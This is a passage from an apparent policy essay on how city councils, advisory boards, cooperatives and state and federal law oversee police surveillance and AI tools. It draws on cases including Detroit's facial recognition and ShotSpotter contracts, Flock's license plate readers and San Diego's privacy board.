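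Confidentiality terms do the most to limit what overseers can see. In the best-known example, from the 2010s, the FBI required local police to sign nondisclosure agreements before buying cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones. Some prosecutors dropped charges to avoid describing the equipment in court. Late disclosure can have a similar effect. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) received Flock's master agreement on March 10 and sent the council its recommendations on March 18, after what it called a brief review.

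The Berkeley board also noticed that voting on each purchase separately would miss the city's growing dependence on one company. The council had three items before it, all with Flock as the only vendor. Together with the existing plate readers, they would have put the department's license plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on Flock's platform. Each item might pass on its merits, but together they would make it much harder for the city to leave Flock.

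Vendors also help their customers win council votes. Flock's *How to Speak to City Councils About Public Safety Technology*, a 2026 guide for police, recommends briefing city managers early and meeting council members before they vote. It suggests spending less time on what the cameras can do and more on policies, audits and local results. Flock offers agencies on-site support and a call to prepare their presentation.

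Much of this advice is good, and residents benefit when police explain their rules, but the council then hears an account of the tool that the seller helped prepare. The guide says that customers control their own data and that sharing is opt-in. Pflugerville had set its system to block statewide and national sharing, but outside agencies still searched its cameras. The guide also presents Oakland's 7–1 vote as a success story and credits the audit logs, approval rules and independent reviews that officials described to the council. Critics in Oakland had pressed for limits of that kind, which Flock now uses to help sell cameras elsewhere.

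After Austin passed its surveillance law in April 2026, Flock Safety paid for an article on the news site Axios, *Flock on Austin's path for safer public tech*. In it, Flock wrote that, according to local officials, plate readers could have helped in an investigation that May. Such advertising is legal and open and does not amount to capture, but a resident group like Secure Justice can't match the budget.

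Councils can push back on vendors by delaying contracts. Dunwoody, Georgia, held up a Flock contract in early 2026 after records showed that company employees had accessed private camera feeds connected to the city's network. Officials negotiated for two months before approving the deal, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). Councilmember John Heneghan said he knew of no other city that had gone so far.

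### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police contracted with DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, for facial recognition software in 2017. Pandey and Saxena write that the department did this without public input or council approval, but they are probably wrong about the council. Hicks and White, who worked for the civilian board that oversees the department, the Board of Police Commissioners, say in *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5* (2019) that the council approved the contract after the department had made it. WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract* dates the approval to July 2017.

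The council voted, but on a contract the police had already made and with no policy for using the software. The first draft of a policy reached the police board in January 2019, about eighteen months later. The department withdrew it in June, partly to remove a section on live video, and sent a new version in August.

The recommendations that Hicks and White marked as new give an idea of what the police drafts lacked. They were a duty to tell the board about every upgrade to the algorithm, regular internal audits with results reported to the board, and a ban on sharing facial recognition data with immigration agencies. By then, the police had been using the system for almost two years.

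When Detroit's facial recognition contract expired in 2020, the city council had a chance to reconsider. Before the vote, officials said the police could keep using the software whatever the council decided, because the city had bought it outright. Ikonomova (2020) reported in *Detroit will continue to use facial recognition regardless of council vote* that only upgrades, maintenance and licensing were up for renewal. By then the software had contributed to at least two wrongful arrests.

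Thirty-two people spoke at the September meeting, and the overwhelming majority opposed the contract, according to WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*. The council approved it 6–3. Tawana Petty, an organizer, had told members that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool.

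A city can get rid of a rented system by letting the contract lapse. Buying software outright made Detroit's police more independent of both the vendor and the council. People who favor ownership as a way to gain control need to ask which part of the city would own the software.

### The 2021 ordinance and its exceptions

Years of campaigning led the council to adopt the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in 2021. Like other surveillance ordinances, it requires a report, a hearing and a council vote. The department must post its report on the city's website at least 14 days before any hearing. The council must weigh benefits against costs and also find that the tool won't have a disparate impact on any group.

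Petty had worked on the draft but withdrew her support. She told BridgeDetroit in 2023 that the police had contributed "too many carve outs." One lets departments use a technology without following the ordinance in emergencies, which it calls "exigent circumstances." Petty objected that the police would define an emergency themselves and that the council would approve extensions in closed session. The ordinance does not specifically define "exigent circumstances," according to BridgeDetroit's review of the law's first two years.

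It isn't clear whether the police have ever used this exception. BridgeDetroit's review gives no example, and the most important court case about the ordinance did not involve it. The ordinance's annual reports might have shown any uses, but they are hard to obtain. The council's report is due online by April 30 each year, but BridgeDetroit learned that the city would release it only after a formal records request. The latest annual report from the police dated from 2019.

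The department does define "exigent circumstances," but for warrants rather than the ordinance. Its manual lets officers use a cell-site simulator without a warrant only in exigent circumstances "as that term is defined in this directive," with a ranking officer's approval (Detroit Police Department's *Cell-Site Simulator* (2025)). This is still the kind of arrangement that Petty feared.

The police may not have needed the emergency exception, because a much wider one exempted tools the city already had from the ordinance's reporting requirement. By 2021 these included facial recognition, license plate readers and gunshot sensors. In 2023 the council bought police fingerprint scanners for $64,650 without a report. Gabriela Santiago-Romero, who cast the only vote against the purchase, said afterward that she should have held up the contract.

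### The gunshot sensor lawsuit

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and sends its location to the police. Detroit began using it in parts of two precincts in 2020. In 2022 the police asked to extend that contract, at $1.5 million, and to cover more areas for $7 million. Judge Brock Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, set out the order of events for the Michigan Court of Appeals:

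| 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June and July | Council committee considers the contracts without a report |
| September 12 | Council president asks the police for the report |
| September 14 | Police chief sends it to the council |
| September 27 | Council approves the extension |
| September 28 | City posts the report online |
| October 4 | Council discusses the expansion |
| October 11 | Council approves the expansion |

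Residents sued in November 2022. The city argued that ShotSpotter was exempt as an existing technology. According to BridgeDetroit, one of the city's lawyers said the council could have shown "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approved the contract. The trial judge let the contracts stand in 2023. He accepted that the city had posted the report 14 days before the October 11 vote, although it was posted on September 28, 13 days before.

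The appeals court reversed much of this in October 2025. It held that an old tool can be exempt only if the council has approved it under the ordinance at least once, which closes most of the gap residents had complained about. It also held that the city had repeatedly broken the posting rule, because the 14 days run before each hearing, not just before the final vote. The residents lost their challenge to the report's contents. They thought its answers were inadequate, but the ordinance sets no standard for a good answer, and the court found that the report covered every required subject.

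The judges then wrote that it was "not at all clear that there is any remedy." They noted that the police had held real public meetings before the votes and that nothing in the contracts conflicted with the ordinance. The residents had cited older Michigan cases in which courts threw out contracts because a city had broken its own bidding rules. The court was reluctant to go that far and sent the question of a remedy back to the trial judge. John Philo, a lawyer with the Sugar Law Center, told BridgeDetroit that the law has a double standard, because a contractor can lose its contract when a bidding rule is broken, but there may be no consequences for anyone when an oversight rule is broken.

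Detroit's $7 million ShotSpotter contract ran until June 30, 2026. That day the city council voted 5–4 to renew it for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). The extension lasts nine months (Osborne and Herak, *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate*, 2026). The police also plan to ask for competing bids (The Detroit News, *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*).

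Throughout this period the council depended on the police for information about ShotSpotter. The former police chief had presented ShotSpotter as a way to stop shootings, but the company's contract does not guarantee that the system prevents crime. In October 2023 Tate asked the department how many arrests and recovered guns the sensors had led to. A month later he still had no answer, and a member of the police board said the board also struggled to get data. In 2025 a deputy chief put the totals at 131 arrests and 244 firearms, but nobody can tell from those numbers how many arrests the police would have made from ordinary 911 calls alone.

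The police board has had some success. It published a report showing that only one of nine facial recognition searches in a year had produced a lead, according to BridgeDetroit, and the police have sent it oversight reports on new park cameras. But its membership is open to influence. Harvey Santana, a former state legislator, joined the board despite concerns about his career as a public safety lobbyist and his role as a reserve sheriff's officer, BridgeDetroit reported.

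### Which bodies resist which kind of capture

| | Managers | Vendors | The agency under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative with its own software and engineers | Exposed, because staff control what members learn | Largely protected | Rarely an issue, since members use the tool themselves |
| Cooperative that rents software | Exposed | Exposed, and too small to bargain hard | Rarely an issue |
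| City with an ordinance | Exposed if staff decide which tools need a vote | Partly protected, unless trials and gifts come first | Bound by the procedure but still supplies the facts |
| Advisory commission alone | Less exposed, because members don't run anything | Exposed to late documents | Exposed, because the agency can ignore it |

A cooperative that owns its software no longer depends on a vendor, but its own staff gain power. An ordinance can require an agency to ask the council's permission to use a tool, but the council hears the case for the tool from the agency. A town could combine the two by using an ordinance to govern a system that a cooperative runs, although the council would then depend on the cooperative's managers for information.

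### Four safeguards

Term limits would have done little at Pedernales while directors chose their own successors. They could have strengthened Fuelberg, because a board of newcomers would have relied more on the one person with thirty years there. In Detroit, Tate backed facial recognition in 2020, pressed the police for ShotSpotter data in 2023 and, as council president in 2026, objected that nobody had told him about the drone application. Overseers learn what to ask over time, and short term limits lose that experience. Limits make more sense for managers and vendor contracts than for the people who oversee them.

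Open records have worked better. A records request exposed the outside searches in Pflugerville, and news reporting on Detroit's missing reports made the ordinance's failures public. Cooperatives often fall outside public records laws, which is why the Texas legislators wanted those laws to cover Pedernales. The right to see records also has to cover contractors. Pedernales's own books would have shown payments to a law firm, but only the firm's records would have shown who got the money. For AI, this means access to the vendor's search logs and error reports.

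The Pedernales case is also the best argument for independent counsel, because the lawyer who should have warned the board was arranging the payments. Nobody accused Detroit's lawyers of anything similar, but the city's Law Department argued in court that an ordinance the council had passed did not apply to the police. A council or commission that wants to know whether its own law covers a tool should have a lawyer who will not later have to defend the agency. Hiring one for a few days a year, when contracts come up, would probably be enough.

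Members and residents have had mixed results in court. The 2007 lawsuit at Pedernales succeeded. Sixteen years later, members of another Texas cooperative, Sam Houston Electric, alleged that it had failed to return capital credits, the surplus a cooperative holds on its members' behalf. An arbitrator dismissed their claims, finding they had no private right to sue for immediate payment or over alleged mismanagement, according to *Judge Finalizes Sam Houston Electric Coop Win Against Capital Credits Class Claims* (2023) by Holland & Knight, the firm that represented the cooperative.

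The Detroit residents could sue only because the sensors covered some neighborhoods and not others. The ordinance gave them no right to go to court, so the judges looked for people whom ShotSpotter affected differently from the rest of the city and found them in the Eighth Precinct. By that reasoning, a camera system that covered Detroit evenly might leave nobody able to sue.

Nearly three years passed between the Detroit lawsuit and the appeal ruling, and by then the larger contract had less than nine months left. An ordinance could avoid much of this delay by letting any resident sue, as Oakland's does, and by setting the consequence of a violation in advance. For example, a contract approved without a timely report could lapse after 90 days unless the council posts the report, holds the hearing and votes again. The city would then have a reason to post the report on time, and a judge would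 not have to devise a remedy.

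## Size, shared systems and higher law

Even if a town writes all of these safeguards into its ordinance, the outcome can still depend on people elsewhere. The town may be too small to run or examine a tool. The vendor keeps the town's license plate records in a database that also serves thousands of other agencies. The state legislature or Congress can override the ordinance.

The usual proposal for dealing with these limits is federation, in which local bodies make their own decisions but share work that is expensive to do alone, such as developing software, running tests and drafting contract terms. Federation deals fairly well with small size, but it helps less with shared databases and gives local bodies little protection from a legislature that wants to overrule them.

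### A cooperative with members around the world

Cooperatives usually find democracy harder as they grow and when their members have little in common. *Organizational Democracy Revisited* (2026), a case study in the journal Business & Society, examines Honeypot, a platform cooperative for online sex workers that tried to overcome both problems through its design. Delilah D'lune, a software engineer and performer, founded it in 2019 as an alternative to sites like OnlyFans. About 240 people from around the world joined its chat server, including sex workers, programmers and designers.

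Honeypot advertised its politics and relied on them, rather than on screening applicants, to attract like-minded people, especially after OnlyFans announced a ban on adult content in August 2021 (which it soon dropped). Six committees ran the work, mostly by consensus. Each elected a "bottomliner", who posted a weekly summary but had no authority over the others. The whole membership could overturn a committee's decision in an online vote that closed within 24 hours and needed 66 percent to pass. One committee, made up of two representatives from each of several minority groups, reviewed proposals for harm to members of those groups. It could ask for revisions but had no veto.

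This way of making decisions worked. Members agreed almost unanimously on many proposals despite their different jobs and time zones. But the cooperative did not launch its platform. It found no investors, and volunteers gradually left after 2021 because they had to earn a living elsewhere. When D'lune took time off for surgery, much of the work stopped. The cooperative also had no procedure for suspending a member who behaved badly.

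Outside companies also limited what members could decide. Payment processors require human review of adult content, so Honeypot planned to have sex workers check each other's videos before publication. D'lune pointed out that a reviewer could sell a video before its maker did. Members disliked the arrangement but had no other way to take card payments.

Tran first studied the cooperative in a master's thesis, *When was honey ever made with one bee in a hive?* (2022). The evidence consists of interviews with the founder and five administrators, up to 1,600 chat messages and a few voting threads, so it tells us little about members who stayed silent. Honeypot is also smaller than READ-COOP, and the case tests distance and diversity much more than size. Members had a friendly discussion about what programmers should earn compared with performers, but there was no money to divide yet.

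Honeypot's methods made voting easy, but its main problem was paying for software. That problem is common, and platform cooperatives remain rare. *Paradoxical Tensions as a Double-Edged Sword*, which covers 48 platform cooperatives in Europe and draws on interviews with 16 founders, describes the cooperatives' growth as slow but steady.

### Copying guifi.net and linking networks

An organization can spread its costs without growing if others copy it and share the expensive parts. European researchers hoped to do this with guifi.net. The Commons for Europe project ran pilots in "bottom-up broadband". Barcelo and colleagues described this approach as a descendant of community networks, with users keeping tight control and local authorities sometimes helping. Six years later, *Bringing Information Centric Networking to Challenged Environments* (2018) still called guifi.net the largest network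 of its kind in the world and recommended it as a "guiding light" for developing regions.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the model will transfer. It credits guifi.net's success to hundreds of volunteers and to public officials willing to commit to the work, in a country where nearly everyone could already get online. Even at guifi.net the number of volunteers was falling by 2019.

The license is the easiest part to copy because anyone can translate it. The compensation system needs several operators with customers to lose, and the foundation needs a regulator that will register it. Zenzeleni, the South African network, had to get an exemption from the country's ordinary licensing rules.

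Freifunk in Germany is closer to a federation. Local groups, most covering one town or region, run their own networks. They share router software and a short text called the Pico Peering Agreement, in which each node's owner promises to pass on other people's traffic without charging or interfering. The groups also worked together on a legal problem that no household could have handled alone. German courts used to hold people who opened their WiFi to strangers responsible for what the strangers downloaded. Many Freifunk groups therefore sent the traffic through servers that their associations ran, so copyright holders could not trace a download to a particular home. Parliament changed the law in 2017.

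Similarly, bicycle courier collectives in several countries use the same CoopCycle software while remaining separate businesses. If twenty cooperatives the size of New York's Drivers Cooperative in 2024 had split its monthly engineering bill, each driver's share would have been about $25 instead of $500.

Federation can also make it expensive for members to leave. Kit Carson, a New Mexico electric cooperative, partly owned the larger cooperative that later demanded tens of millions of dollars to let it leave. A federation that runs software should probably set the price of leaving when it starts, and let any member take a working copy of the code. With those terms, size looks like the easiest of the three limits to overcome, at least where the difficulty is money or engineering. Federation doesn't give members more free time, and the people who attend its meetings have to come from the same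 small pool of active members.

### How plate records leave a city

A city that rents license plate readers can make rules about who may search the records, but the vendor's system applies them. An officer looking for a car types in the plate, gives a reason and chooses how widely to search. The system then checks the records of every camera whose owner shares with that officer's department. Customers of Flock, one such vendor, can share with particular agencies, with their whole state or with a national network. A department that wants to search other states' cameras through the national network has to share its own.

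The news site 404 Media reported that in May 2025 a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The search included cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal.

An agency without access can also ask someone who has it. That same month, 404 Media reported that local and state police had run more than 4,000 searches either for federal officers or for reasons that seemed related to immigration. It found the searches in a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. Other agencies had run most of them, but Danville's log recorded them because its cameras were among those searched.

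Sometimes the vendor itself gives an outside agency access. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state, in violation of Illinois law. Flock said it had paused its pilot programs with federal agencies.

Pflugerville shows how hard it is to check locally how other agencies use a city's cameras. The 1.6 million outside searches of its cameras in six months come to about 8,700 a day. Reviewing one in a thousand, at two minutes each, would take more than fifty hours. The reviewer would see only the reasons that officers in other cities had typed, and could not tell from them which were false. Ending the contract, as San Diego's council voted to do in November 2026, stops the supply of new records but does not retrieve those that other agencies have already copied into their files.

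Cities could borrow an idea from guifi.net's license, under which whoever joins has to offer others the same terms. A group of cities would share plate records only with departments that accepted common rules on the purpose of searches and agreed to a joint audit. The group would cut off any department that broke the rules. This seems workable for neighboring towns, whose police often look for the same cars. But their departments would have to give up the national network, which is part of what they pay for, and would still depend on the vendor's settings to keep everyone else out.

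Illinois achieved more than such a group could, because state law restricted what every department in the state could share and a state official had the authority to investigate the vendor. On this problem, higher law can do more for residents than their own city can.

### When an approved tool changes

Much of an AI tool runs on the vendor's servers, so an update can reach every customer at once without anyone visiting the city.

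In October 2025 EFF reported that Flock planned to have its gunshot detectors listen for people in distress, including screams. The microphones would stay on the same poles, so residents who had accepted a device that listens for gunfire would have one that also listens for voices. In 2025 Flock also began letting officers search for a vehicle by typing a description in ordinary words, so a tool that a council approved for looking up plates can now find cars by their appearance.

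A contract can require notice of such changes, but a city also needs a way to detect changes that the vendor considers minor. One method is to keep a fixed set of test cases. Suppose a town saves 1,000 photographs of license plates from all its neighborhoods, with the correct numbers. The approved version of the software misreads 20 of them, and after an update it misreads 40. Both versions read the same photographs, so chance explains much less of the difference than it would with two separate samples. Once the set existed, the test would take a clerk perhaps an hour. It would catch a loss of accuracy, but someone would still have to read the vendor's announcements to find new features.

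Language models are harder to keep unchanged, because the companies that sell access to them retire old versions, often within a year or two. A city may spend months testing a version and then lose access to it. It could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, so that the city can run it on its own machines and decide when to change it. The city would have to install security fixes itself and would usually have to accept somewhat lower quality. READ-COOP gives institutions some of the same control by offering a version of Transkribus that runs on their own servers.

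Federation is more useful here than for plate records, because every customer gets the same update. If forty cities use a product, one of them can test the new version and warn the other 39. The GovAI Coalition, which already shares contract templates, would be an obvious place to organize this. The cities would still need a contract that lets them delay an update until the results are in, and a vendor is more likely to agree if forty customers insist.

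### How states stopped cities from building broadband

American cities have had long experience of the third limit. Where private companies were slow to offer fast internet service, some cities built their own networks, often through a city-owned electric utility. The companies asked state legislatures to stop them. By 2016 more than 20 states restricted or prohibited such networks, according to a count by the Education Commission of the States that Campus Technology's *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States* (2016) summarized. The laws took several forms:

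| Restriction | States that had it in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Voters must approve the service in a referendum | Alabama, Colorado, Louisiana, Minnesota, North Carolina, Utah |
| The city may serve only its existing territory | Alabama, North Carolina, Tennessee |
| The city must do a feasibility study or prove that the network will be profitable | Florida, Louisiana, Utah and others |
| The statute contains a prohibition | Missouri, Nebraska, Nevada, Texas, Washington |

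Conditions can keep cities out of the broadband market almost as effectively as a ban. North Carolina's are among the toughest, according to *25 State Laws that Protect Corporate Interests and Impede Competition*, published by BroadbandNow, a site that compares internet providers. A city there must give competitors commercially sensitive information on request and add "phantom costs" to its prices, meaning expenses that a private company would have and the city does not. If a city can serve a household for $40 a month, and a private company would pay another $12 in taxes and interest, the city must charge at least $52. It then can't undercut a cable company that charges $50, even though its own cost is only $40.

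The companies argued that city networks compete unfairly. A city pays no income tax, borrows cheaply and controls the streets and often the poles that its rivals need. If its network fails, taxpayers cover the loss. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million to build a fiber network and sold it to Google for $1 in 2013, and residents went on paying the debt. BroadbandNow's *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* treats "fair competition" as a cover for protecting the industry. ILSR, which campaigns for publicly owned networks, alleges in Community Networks' *The State of State Preemption* that lobbyists wrote many of the statutes. It also maintains that community-owned networks almost always offer faster service at lower prices, but a comparison of networks still running leaves out the ones that failed.

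ILSR's most recent count, from after mid-2024, is 16 states. It counted 19 in Community Networks' *Preemption Detente* and later 17 in *The State of State Preemption – Seventeen is the Number*, after Arkansas had removed its restrictions. BroadbandNow's total is higher partly because it includes states like Wyoming and Massachusetts, which only limit the use of state money.

Federal action did not free cities from state limits on their networks. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that a federal law forbidding states to prohibit "any entity" from offering telecommunications service did not protect a state's own cities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) overrode part of North Carolina's law in 2015, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2016. By then the city of Wilson had extended its network to Pinetops, a nearby town of about 1,300 people, and it needed a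 special act of the state legislature to keep serving the town. In Congress, Republicans have proposed banning community networks nationwide, while Democrats have proposed prohibiting state bans.

Colorado's cities eventually overcame a 2005 state law by voting one at a time to opt out of it. More than a hundred cities and counties did so by referendum before the legislature repealed the law in 2023. Cities could not have done the same in states whose laws have no opt-out.

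### Federal and state moves against AI rules

The administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, but at the end of November 2026 none of its actions had the force of a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The table combines that article's chronology with information from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

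| Date | Move | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a single national standard |
| Early June | House draft by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Would override state laws on AI development for three years |
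| July 1 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | Argues that federal rules already override conflicting state laws |
| July | FRONTIER Act, by the same two representatives | Would bar new state and local duties on developers in three areas |
| November 19 | Trahan's revised summary | Would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal one |

The FTC's theory is the most unusual. It holds that companies that "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with a state law risk deceiving consumers, which the FTC can punish, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports. On that view, federal law overrides a state law that forces such changes because the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if courts accepted the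 theory, it would hardly apply to New York City's hiring law, which requires an audit and a notice but does not require changing any score.

Pressure has had some effect even without a statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that governors had already derailed several broad AI bills as too hard on the industry. Legislators have since proposed narrower ones, on subjects like chatbots for children and employers' use of AI. A town with one part-time lawyer is unlikely to withstand this kind of pressure if a state with its own attorney general gives ground.

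The FRONTIER Act would affect cities less than its history suggests. It would bar any "State or political subdivision", which includes cities, only from imposing transparency, independent audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists regulating organizations that deploy AI among the things states could still do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had criticized an earlier version and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

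The list of exceptions also protects "State procurement and use rules", without mentioning cities. After the Supreme Court's broadband ruling, a careful city lawyer would want the word "local" added. The omission could matter if a city bought a chatbot from one of the largest developers and the contract required an independent audit of the model. The company might argue that this was a local auditing duty, while the city would call it a term of purchase.

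State legislatures are the more immediate threat to local rules, since a state can generally override its cities unless its constitution protects them. Several considered bills to restrict local AI rules in 2026, and Texas already had such a law. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, supersedes local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems. Austin, Rollingwood and Pflugerville all adopted their rules later that year. They can argue that a city is managing its own affairs when it chooses what its departments buy, and that much of what they passed concerns cameras and data sharing. These arguments seem reasonable, but a vendor that objects to one of the ordinances can now cite the state law against it.

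A cooperative has an advantage here because its bylaws are private rules, so a law against local ordinances does not apply to them. But states also regulate cooperatives. Mississippi, for example, did not let its electric cooperatives sell internet service until 2019.

Cities in a federation can lobby together, but they can't stop a legislature from passing a law. If one state banned local rules, a federation that spans several states would lose only its members in that state, and its shared tests and contract terms would remain in use in the others. Cities in the state with the ban would have only the influence they could get through purchasing.

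### The European Union's rules for cities

The EU also limits local rules, but it puts duties on cities. Its AI Act is meant to create a single market, so national and local governments generally can't add their own restrictions on AI systems the Act covers. Exceptions include national laws on biometric identification and workers' rights. A city can still decline to buy a system.

The Act calls any organization that uses an AI system in its work a deployer, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets welfare benefits. A city that wants to use AI for these decisions must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who is affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and what the city will do if something goes wrong. The city must also assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority,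 keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. If the city has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses like welfare and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, a European city that wants to know whether its benefits software is fair has to rely mostly on data protection law and its own efforts.

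The EU AI Act would improve on the algorithm register in the Dutch city that De Troya and colleagues studied, where the entry for the welfare program recorded its rights assessment only as "Yes". Public bodies will have to put a summary of their assessment findings in an EU database, most of which anyone can read. A Dutch ombudsman could then compare how several cities assessed similar software without asking each one for its internal documents. But the program in that study, Avola, may not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Act also gives residents no vote, and a city's officials can fulfill every duty under it without the council discussing whether to use the system.

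## Whether local refusals change what is deployed

A right to refuse a tool matters only if somebody uses that right and the tool then stays off. On November 16, 2026, San Diego's city council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end police use of about 500 license plate readers, and the vendor disconnected them within the week. But the council had previously approved the readers against the advice of its privacy board. The city had also switched off a set of streetlight cameras in 2020 and put up another set three years later.

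### San Diego's first streetlight cameras

Around 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight sensors that would tell residents about traffic and parking. More than a year passed before the police realized that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reprinted by PANA, an immigrant group that campaigned against the cameras.

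Civil rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition against the cameras, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off. In 2022 the council passed the TRUST Ordinance, which requires the usual impact reports, use policies and annual reports for both old and new surveillance technologies, according to a compliance guide by the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). The volunteer board reviews these documents and advises the council, which decides each year whether each technology may stay in use.

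San Diego was slow to apply its surveillance ordinance and soon reduced its scope. In July 2023 the council gave departments more time to comply and narrowed the definition of surveillance technology, according to the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval* (2023). The city added exemptions in 2024. The first annual vote took place in December 2025, more than three years after the ordinance passed, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025).

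### The board's advice and the council's votes

| Date | Privacy board | City council |
|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2023 | Rejects the new cameras and plate readers | |
| August 1, 2023 | | Approves the cameras 7–2 and the readers 6–3 |
| November 1, 2023 | Objects to terms of the vendor contract | |
| April 17, 2025 | Advises approving the police's annual report, with changes | |
| November 5, 2025 | Advises stopping the readers until the police meet conditions | |
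| November 12, 2025 | | Committee unanimously declines to follow that advice |
| December 9, 2025 | | Renews the readers 5–3 and the cameras 6–2 |
| April 30, 2026 | Rejects continued use of the readers until the police act on its advice | |
| June 2026 | | Majority votes to keep the readers |
| October 21, 2026 | | Committee unanimously votes to end the contract |
| November 16, 2026 | | Ends the readers 7–0 and the cameras 5–2 |

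In 2023 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board complained of missing information about the vendors and weak safeguards against unauthorized access, according to its *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024). The members present voted unanimously against the purchase, but two members who had drafted an opinion in favor of the cameras stayed away, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023).

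In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board apparently drafted a memo advising the city council to approve the police's license plate readers if the police made certain changes. The final version, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), told the council to stop using them until the police had made the changes. The draft would have let the cameras keep running in the meantime, which is more or less what the council allowed in December. The police rejected two of the board's recommendations and agreed to accept or consider 37, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

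The board had four main conditions. Flock had to attest in writing that it had followed the city's policy and shared no data beyond what the police had reported. A qualified person had to review Flock's security audits. The police had to summarize and answer residents' complaints. They also had to agree in writing with the city's technology department on who was responsible for what.

The request for an attestation shows how little the board could check for itself. Flock keeps the records on Amazon's servers, and the board wrote that there was "no practical independent way to confirm" who else could reach them. The police department's logs cover only its own part of the system. A signed statement would give the city something to hold Flock to, but it would not prove that Flock's claims were true. The board also found that the audit report Flock supplied did not cover privacy, and that apparently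 nobody at the city was reading such reports. The city had no professional privacy staff.

An error by Flock had already let other California police agencies search San Diego's records from December 29, 2023, to January 17, 2024, according to the San Diego Police Department (2025). Times of San Diego reported that the database received nearly 13,000 searches in the program's early weeks. The police found the problem in an internal audit, after they had filed an annual report that omitted it. They say no federal or out-of-state agency gained access, but The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists the Border Patrol and ICE among the searchers. That site mostly summarizes other outlets, so its claim is weaker evidence than a search log would be.

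The board had trouble judging the benefits too. The police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and said vehicle theft fell 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The board asked for context, pointing out that the police counted 11 homicide cases without saying how many homicides the city has in a year. Vehicle thefts also fell 17 percent nationwide in 2024, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, so the cameras might explain three points of San Diego's drop, or none of it.

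In the same memo, the board told the council that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance. Nothing in particular followed, and the next spring a resident told the board that "a law that costs nothing to break is not a law."

### Deployments without a vote

San Diego's ordinance, like Detroit's, lets police skip the procedure in "exigent circumstances". In July 2024 the department used this exception to put cameras at 14 locations in Hillcrest before the Pride festival and nine downtown before Comic-Con. Both events take place every summer on dates the organizers announce well in advance, so neither seems to qualify as an emergency. The board met in May and not again until September.

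In December 2025, the same month the council renewed the license plate readers, the police signed a one-year pilot contract for Flock Nova, software that combines plate records with video, emergency calls and police files. The city decided that Nova was exempt because it would analyze data from tools the council had already approved, so it did not tell the board, the council or the public. Axios obtained the contract four months later through a public records request (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). By then the police said they had never used Nova and no longer planned to.

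Tim Blood, the board's chair, did not dispute the exemption but wanted members to have a say in close cases, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The volunteers can't know what the city is buying unless somebody tells them. Councilmember Henry Foster III thought the police had planned the exemption.

### Why the council changed its mind

Residents' opposition alone did not end the program. Hundreds of people spoke at the December 2025 hearing, most of them against the readers, but the opponents lost the vote 5–3. Councilmember Raul Campillo, a former prosecutor, said at the time that the city had one of the strongest use policies for the technology and that getting rid of it would be short-sighted.

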